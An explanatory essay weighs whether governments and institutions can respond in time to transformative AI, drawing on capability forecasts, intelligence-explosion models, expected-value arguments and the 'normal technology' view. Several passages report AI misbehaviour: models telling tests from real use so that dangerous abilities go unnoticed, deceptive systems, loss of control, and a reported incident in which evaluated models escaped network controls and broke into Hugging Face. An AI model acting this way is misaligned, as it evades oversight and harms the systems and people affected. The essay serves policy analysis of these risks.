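# Will societies recognise and act in time on the risks of transformative AI?

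## What it would mean to act in time

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, defines transformative AI as artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. By this definition, a system is transformative because of its effects on economies and states once people use it, whatever its design. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock still described such AI as only a possibility. Many forecasts concern a related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Experts disagree about when either will arrive, and about whether governments, companies and the public would notice the dangers and act early enough to make a difference.

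Four kinds of danger are at issue. The first is misuse: people employ AI for fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The second danger is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The third is concentration of power, which worries the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. Its report *The closing window for AI governance* raises the possibility that a small group could stage a coup with an AI workforce built to be loyal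 to it alone. The fourth is economic upheaval, with mass loss of jobs and wages. Economists dispute how large it will be. Early evidence collected by Bengio and colleagues showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

### From a sign to a measure that works

Recognising a risk and acting on it are separate, and a government can do either without the other. A successful response has six steps. First, a signal of the danger appears, such as a test result or an accident. Someone with the power to respond gives it attention, then understands what it implies, and a decision follows. Officials or companies implement the decision, and finally the measure reduces the danger.

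Suppose that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Testers may miss this. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can escape notice because models have become better at telling a test from real use. If testers do catch the problem, their memo may reach a ministry in the middle of a budget crisis. A minister who reads it may take "we could not rule this out" to mean "we found nothing". Another may understand it but hold back for fear that developers will move abroad. Parliament may pass a law but leave the responsible agency without the biologists to apply it. Even a capable agency may order safeguards too late, after the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the copies can no longer be recalled.

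Anyone who has worked on flood defences or drug safety would recognise the failures in the middle of that story, but the failures at the start and end have more to do with AI itself.

A response comes in time if it meets a simple condition:

*recognition time + decision time + set-up time < window for action*

Recognition time covers signal, attention and understanding. Decision time covers the choice of a measure, and set-up time runs from that choice until the measure works. Together they make up the lead time. A society acts in time if the lead time fits within the period in which a measure can still prevent a harm or keep it reversible. Both are counted from the first usable sign.

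The condition is a simplification in a few ways. Each risk has its own window. Publishing a model's weights closes one in an afternoon, whereas a government can still repair some of the damage from a bad labour market years later. Part of the work on the left side can also begin before any signal. Winter and Bullock base their case on this. Hiring scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so they expect a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable to be too late. The window can also move, because a measure that slows the development of AI gives every other measure more time.

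The window is the most disputed of the terms. The others can be checked against past cases, such as the EU's AI Act, which CFG notes took over three years to pass. No comparable record exists for the window, because its length depends on how fast AI improves, how capable it must be before a given harm becomes possible, how quickly people adopt it, and whether anyone can undo the damage. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes that AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, and marks a break if it overwhelms them within months. This test is sensible, but it gives an answer only once the change is under way, which is late for anyone who must decide beforehand.

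### Too fast to follow, too early to know

Technology tends to change faster than law and regulators can follow, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. In AI, according to CFG, rules take years while the technology changes in months. Knowledge about AI lags as well as law. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained the decision to issue an update to a report that governments had expected once a year. Since January, the best models had gone from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields.

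Steady percentage growth is also easy to misread. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly predicting that growth would level off or fall while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. The case is only a mild warning about missed dangers, because the growth of solar power wasn't a threat, but it shows that a competent institution can misread a trend in its own field for years.

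Moving faster would not solve the whole problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of acting early and guessing wrong. The US Congress passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They add that a law written in ignorance can become as hard to change as the technology it was meant to steer.

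Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes much the same dilemma for AI, though without naming Collingridge. He writes that it is inherently hard to regulate risks that do not exist yet, and that waiting until researchers understand them well could mean waiting until the risk of catastrophe is already too high. (Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's side of this the evidence dilemma.) He also observes that AI no longer has stable and well-understood limits, which makes the problem worse than in Collingridge's account. If each generation of models brings new abilities, the period of ignorance keeps restarting while dependence on the technology keeps growing.

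### How fast AI is moving

Arguments about the window lean heavily on one chart. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon: the time that skilled people typically need for tasks which a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

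*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the model's results. The horizon is the *t* at which *p* equals one half, so log *t* = *a*/*b*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person; on tasks it completes, the model usually finishes several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

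On the first version of the measure, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 came out at 131 days, a little over four months. The old tasks had given 165 days for the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the much later GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Over three years, roughly the time the AI Act needed, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, and one that doubles every 131 days grows more than 300-fold.

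The best models have since become hard to place on the chart. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate a horizon, and these models failed too few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

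METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

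Outsiders have also checked the statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 models and found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it. But the slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

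People also dispute how far any of this describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. In those figures, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an upward correction by Naam. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. An expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so some gap was to be expected, but not one this large. The results look stronger if a lower success rate is accepted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours was 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

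Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that societies have less time to act. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Its best guess, reported in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. This would be a partial form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If this effect strengthens, governments will have less time to act while they are still trying to measure it. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers outside the company have to trust METR's estimate.

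Given measurements like these, forecasts unsurprisingly differ widely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the Anthropic investigation, Zvi uses what he calls a naive extrapolation to suggest that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, gives a median of three years to AGI, even though its author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. Winter and Bullock claim only that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Bengio and colleagues give no date. They think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

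These forecasts do not all concern the same event, and none estimates when a particular harm would become irreversible. Still, a government that needs three years after the first sign to put a working measure in place would be far too late if Zvi's extrapolation held and a dangerous system soon followed, but would have time to spare if progress stalled.

One camp thinks there is little time to act and measures take a long time to put in place, so today's institutions will act too late. Another expects AI to spread slowly enough for law, markets and public bodies to adjust, as Makrehchi argues they eventually did to earlier technological revolutions. A third expects governments to act once a disaster that everyone can see forces them to, rather than through foresight or gradual adjustment.

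## The view that institutions are too slow for what is at stake

People who expect institutions to act too late combine a forecast about AI with claims about the size of the harm and the way governments work. Written out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within years.
2. Some of the harms it could bring would be vast or irreversible.
3. Institutions work at a pace set by slower technologies.
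4. So it is unreasonable to respond at the ordinary pace and with ordinary effort.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, was an early statement of this view, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. It said that AI might outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next, and put the share of AI publications that deal with safety at 1 to 3%. It also said that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. Later versions of the argument give nearer dates and say more about how AI progress could speed up.

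### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare the growth of human and AI research capacity. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do was growing about 25-fold a year, because developers were adding computing power and using it more efficiently. This difference matters little while AI does a small share of research. Once AI systems can do almost all the intellectual work of research, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems will likely reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one.

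Progress would not rise in proportion to research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Using a standard growth model that allows for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of progress into ten years. In their conservative scenario, where developers can't enlarge their training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own development, AI research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. That is about a thousand times what is needed even after they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment.

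MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, though, that most of the century's progress could come from fields that need few physical experiments, such as mathematics and computer science. A hundred years of mathematics would give parliaments far fewer hard decisions than a hundred years of new weapons and medicines. Their calculation is therefore better evidence for fast scientific progress than for many hard political decisions at once.

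Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine an earlier step, in which AI takes over AI research itself. The 22 authors of this September paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their model uses *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the research labour that goes into improving it:

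*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software is equivalent to more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from a study of three subfields of AI, with central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as it is today.

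Those figures are less certain than they look. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, where the acceleration dies out. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some gains that the study attributes to better software may be due to more hardware. The 17 months begin only at full automation and don't account for shortages of computing power and data. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head for infinity only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. At present, a single training run can take three months or more. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever heading for infinity, and a legislature might struggle to keep up with that too.

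Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI handles research projects of several months by mid-2028. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for February 2026 provides a rough check. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it passes 1,000 hours by mid-2028, about six months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, as on METR's older and longer trend, it reaches only about 200 hours, or five weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that some feedback loop is already running, but notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated their work. It also distinguishes making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more kinds of task. Progress from cheaper AI alone eventually stalls, because the tasks that still need people hold up the rest.

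All this supports a modest form of the first premise. A very fast acceleration is possible within a few years, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely it is.

### Harms that nobody could reverse

Speed matters more if societies cannot repair the damage afterwards, and Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they could. AI might help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject patients one at a time. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance and the skill to notice faults, which a faulty system could pass on to its successors. Checks on power could also fail, because they work only while no state, company or branch of government can vastly out-think the others, and a rival that feared such a lead might strike first.

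One reply is that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would solve these problems and an unsafe one would make them irrelevant, so only the safety of the AI itself needs work now. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some opportunities disappear before such help arrives. At present neither the United States nor China knows which of them would lead, and each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it. They could make a binding agreement to share now, but once one side has won, it has no reason to agree. Similarly, a group that used a moderately capable AI to seize a government would also control the later, better AI that might have undone the seizure.

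Chan and colleagues call these impacts uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give societies more time. It could speed up safety work too.

### Institutions built for a slower pace

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, because their powers are so grave. Slowness would also delay AI's benefits. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and Amodei expects a wave of AI-designed drugs to overload it.

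MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the mismatch with a thought experiment. If the events of the century after 1925 had taken place within ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Speeding up technology tenfold without speeding up people has the same effect as keeping technology at its usual pace and having everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

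Their real-life example is less one-sided. In the middle of a pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. But the process usually takes seven to eight years, so the case also shows how quickly an agency can move when it has to.

Critics object to different parts of the argument. Those who expect AI to spread slowly deny that its largest effects will come within years, and some add that institutions adapt faster than the third premise implies. Those who count on a visible disaster to prompt action agree that governments are slow in quiet times but deny that they must stay slow. Someone who rejects the second premise has to show that defences will keep up or that societies can repair the damage, and Chan and colleagues concede that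 attack and defence might stay balanced in cyberspace. One can also accept all three premises and still distrust the conclusion. CFG wants much faster institutions, but it worries that the EU acted prematurely with the AI Act and may have committed itself to rules that won't fit how AI develops.

### What a small probability supports

Suppose that a catastrophe that would kill one billion people has a 5% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 50 million lives. A measure that cuts the chance by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, would save 5 million lives in expectation. If the chance were only 0.1%, the same one-tenth cut would save 100,000. Nobody has measured either probability, and the example only shows how the expected number of lives saved depends on the probability.

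The lower figure still justifies substantial precautions. US agencies commonly value a life saved by regulation at $10 million or more, so 100,000 lives are worth at least $1 trillion. Inspectors, reporting rules, test laboratories and emergency plans cost a small fraction of that, so they would be worth having even if they cut the risk by much less than a tenth. This is consistent with the claim by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon.

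Unlike cheap preparation, delay postpones benefits. If AI-assisted medicine would prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. If that delay cut the risk by a tenth, it would clearly be worth it at a probability of 5% and clearly not at 0.1%. The break-even probability is 0.6%, though the 1% is also a guess, and a larger benefit would raise the break-even point. The case for cheap preparation therefore holds over a wide range of probabilities, while the case for a pause depends on the actual probability.

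An obvious objection is that expected-value calculations like these can justify anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a trillion future people comes to a million expected deaths, and no government should set its budget according to who names the largest number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, is nearly open to this objection when it warns that a very severe event can be just as worrying at a low probability.

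But 0.1% is not a tiny probability by the standards of safety engineering. Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be about a one-in-a-billion event per hour of flight. A fair calculation should also count the harm a measure does, as the example of delayed medicine shows, and tie the probability to a mechanism that others can check. Better data could show that *r* is below 1, for instance. Policy can also limit the harm from a false alarm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows. These replies show that the risk deserves attention, but they don't establish its probability, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate it from and *r* doesn't measure how likely anyone is to die.

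### Who gains from the warning

Several people who give this warning run the companies that cause the risk. A product that frightens people also impresses them, which helps attract investors and customers. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that top AI figures believed they had reached the singularity, the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Strict rules can also favour large firms over small ones, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

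Amodei's essay does not really address this suspicion. It responds to the opposite complaint, from people in the industry who think AI needs better marketing. He replies that the public is worried because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He may be sincere, but a company that felt no such duty could publish the same words.

A better answer is that many people without a company to promote say the same. Only four of the September paper's 22 authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation. Hinton left Google in 2023, and according to Fortune (2026) his timeline is longer than the company leaders'. He expects AI to match Einstein within about 20 years, though perhaps not in the next few. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm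 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He said this when announcing that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team.

These people are less independent than their number suggests. Seven people who co-wrote the *Science* paper also signed the September 2026 paper, and academics have commercial ties too. Jeff Clune, who signed both, disclosed in the *Science* paper that he advised Google DeepMind.

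The developers' conflict of interest is a reason to doubt their evidence more than their motives, and much of what is known about the automation of AI research comes from them. Anthropic, for example, reports that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within six months in 2026. Outsiders can't check this figure without access. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring standard reports on automation, to officials and outside auditors. Readers who distrust the companies have more reason to support this measure.

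### From the stakes to a measure

Accepting every premise of this view doesn't settle what to do, because high stakes make a measure that works more valuable and one that backfires more harmful. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, Amodei writes that if a company fixes a rigid list of requirements for future models, those that matter very little will probably take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks won't be on the list at all. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies. For this reason Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026, and Amodei endorsed mandatory testing of frontier models in June 2026, once he judged that the risks had become clear.

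Measures can also work against each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that merging all advanced AI development into a single project would relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would put enormous power in a few hands. Strict rules in one country might allow countries without them to take the lead.

The stakes are a reason to search harder for measures that work, and to start with those that are useful whatever happens. Chan and colleagues' first priority is better information about AI research inside companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest raising government salaries for experts and letting civil servants use the best AI models. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers, so that a series of small advances doesn't go unnoticed.

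### Prepare, slow down or stop

People who share the premises still want very different things. Those who stress preparation think nobody knows enough to commit to one course. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, a US research institute, advises the American government to spend money now to keep its options open. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality follows the same logic.

Others doubt that preparation can keep up unless AI slows down. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to pace the automation of AI research, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. In September, Amodei also called on the industry to coordinate its pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse want a gentler pace too, and consider regulation and a secure lead for one group of countries, but they also suggest starting the intelligence explosion *earlier*. If researchers find the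 easy software improvements now, fewer remain for AI to find in a rush later, and progress peaks at a lower speed. People who want a pause would regard that as reckless, though they share the aim of giving institutions more time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for an international ban because they think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. If the probability of that outcome is near one, the example above favours delay almost regardless of what is lost by waiting, and preparing for life after superintelligence makes little sense. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a less restrictive measure, confining frontier research to one secure international facility.

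The choice between these courses depends largely on how likely catastrophe is if development continues with better safeguards, and partly on whether a halt would hold. CFG notes that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what software runs inside it, so a country that stopped could not be sure that its rivals had stopped too. A government could also misuse the power to stop AI research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed mechanism that lets officials slow every company except a favoured one.

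## The view that institutions will adapt as they have before

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, not years. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term allows for large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They call their position a worldview and a forecast of the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and leave out military AI.

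### Why better models take decades to change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which AI progress reaches the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, often along with changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

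AI products develop slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to master chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data. But this process took over two decades because nobody could safely let unproven cars learn on busy streets. High test scores can hide this difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards memorised knowledge, while a good legal filing depends on judgement that is hard to score.

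Users are cautious too. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic shows why caution is sensible. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it used information that would come too late on a ward.

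Adoption can be slow even where safety matters little. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. Generative AI seems to have spread faster. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

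More recent figures still show gradual adoption. The US Census Bureau, asking the same question each time, found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%, although adoption rarely follows a straight line. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is gradual across the economy as a whole. However, AI companies have far more influence than the average firm on how fast AI improves, and Anthropic's figures on its own research suggest that these companies adopt their own products almost at once.

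Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement might one day speed up methods without limit. They think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, and point out that researchers in crowded fields tend to gather around established ideas. Their August 2026 post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they list in *At a glance* among their most important essays, draws on two case studies. In both, AI agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they suggest that agents' ability to do the engineering is a poor guide to whether they can do the research.

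### Who stays in control

Extra time would help little if people could not control AI systems. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they think people can decide how much power to hand over. Engineers already have many ways to limit a system's power, such as giving it only the access it needs, monitoring it while it runs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

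On this view, companies will mostly want such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. Cruise deployed self-driving cars more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. Its harms were hard to trace to a product, competition pushed companies towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so their optimism depends on people being able to see who caused the harm.

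Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to trust AI systems with more important tasks only as the systems prove reliable on lesser ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. A deceptive system could behave well on the early tasks and badly later, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

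They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They see no reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they reject expected-value arguments as a basis for policy. But if the probability can't be reliably estimated, an estimate close to zero is as ungrounded as one of 5%.

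### Harm before release

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than while developers build it. The incident of July 2026 does not fit that claim well. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, so slow adoption by customers could not have delayed the harm. The models were also being tested, the stage at which the paperclip robot's faults were supposed to come out safely.

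A defender of the 2025 essay could reasonably reply that a test involving real computers, tools and shared networks is already a kind of deployment, and that the failures were familiar to security engineers, who know how to isolate systems and restrict access. The incident would then support better containment and the emphasis on ordinary controls. But if such a test counts as deployment, slow diffusion no longer provides the time it was meant to, because a developer can begin the test as soon as it has a model.

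In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, two months before the incident, the same writers had already narrowed their claim that societies will have time to adapt. They based their view of jobs and growth on slow diffusion, but their view of misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The incident shows that this exception also applies to accidents.

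It also exposes a gap in the incentives they rely on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, points out that American employers are liable for harm their employees do in the course of business, but this rule doesn't cover AI agents. Existing law probably can't deal with damage done by agents that a company uses only internally. Cato therefore suggests that Congress clarify the law so developers bear these costs.

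### Resilience instead of restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main defence against catastrophic risks. They take the term from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on publishing model weights to try to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

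The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to steal passwords. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the model has no basis for refusing only the thief. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Governments could similarly reduce the danger of biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

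In the May 2026 essay, they add an example from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to find its flaws, have for years searched faster than any person can, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they had deeper access to their own systems. They also acknowledge the harm such transitions can cause. When computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids could be in similar trouble now.

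They oppose nonproliferation because they think it would fail suddenly. They estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, and the techniques for building AI are widely known. If a country relied on keeping AI in a few hands, one theft of model weights or one cheaper training method could leave it exposed. Meanwhile, everyone else would depend on a handful of models and be affected by the same flaws.

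Much of this programme should appeal to people who expect institutions to act too late. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, more experts in government and accident reporting would help whether or not AI is a normal technology. The two sides conflict over measures such as promoting open models and spreading authority among many regulators. These would strengthen competition and defence if AI is normal, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the same measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend them, cautiously and with readiness to change course, although developers cannot recall an open model once they have published it.

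Timing is the larger weakness. If attackers get a new capability within months, hospitals have only months to prepare, and the budgets, procedures and habits that slow every other use of AI also slow their adoption of defences. The same slow diffusion that protects jobs therefore delays security. This makes a few months' head start for defenders more valuable than it sounds, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could provide one.

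Resilience also needs capable government. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to pass warnings to thousands of local organisations. In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that veto points and procedure have built up over decades and made it hard for the American state to act. They had seen no concrete federal action by then, even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They conclude that the United States has to get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be right, but it is close to what the first camp means by saying that institutions are too slow.

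### What premature rules can cost

Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", as Winter and Bullock describe it, is that governments should enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but add no special rules for AI. Winter and Bullock concede that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies in a way that does more good than harm.

Personal computers made the Audio Home Recording Act outdated almost at once, but that mistake was fairly harmless. Rules do more damage when they fix categories that people then have to work around. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats a program that reads scanned forms like one that rejects applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such rules can lock in business models and discourage new forms of human oversight, because a firm may gain nothing by supervising a system well if its legal duties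 depend only on whether the system is fully automated. But they don't oppose all rules. When the US aviation regulator set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

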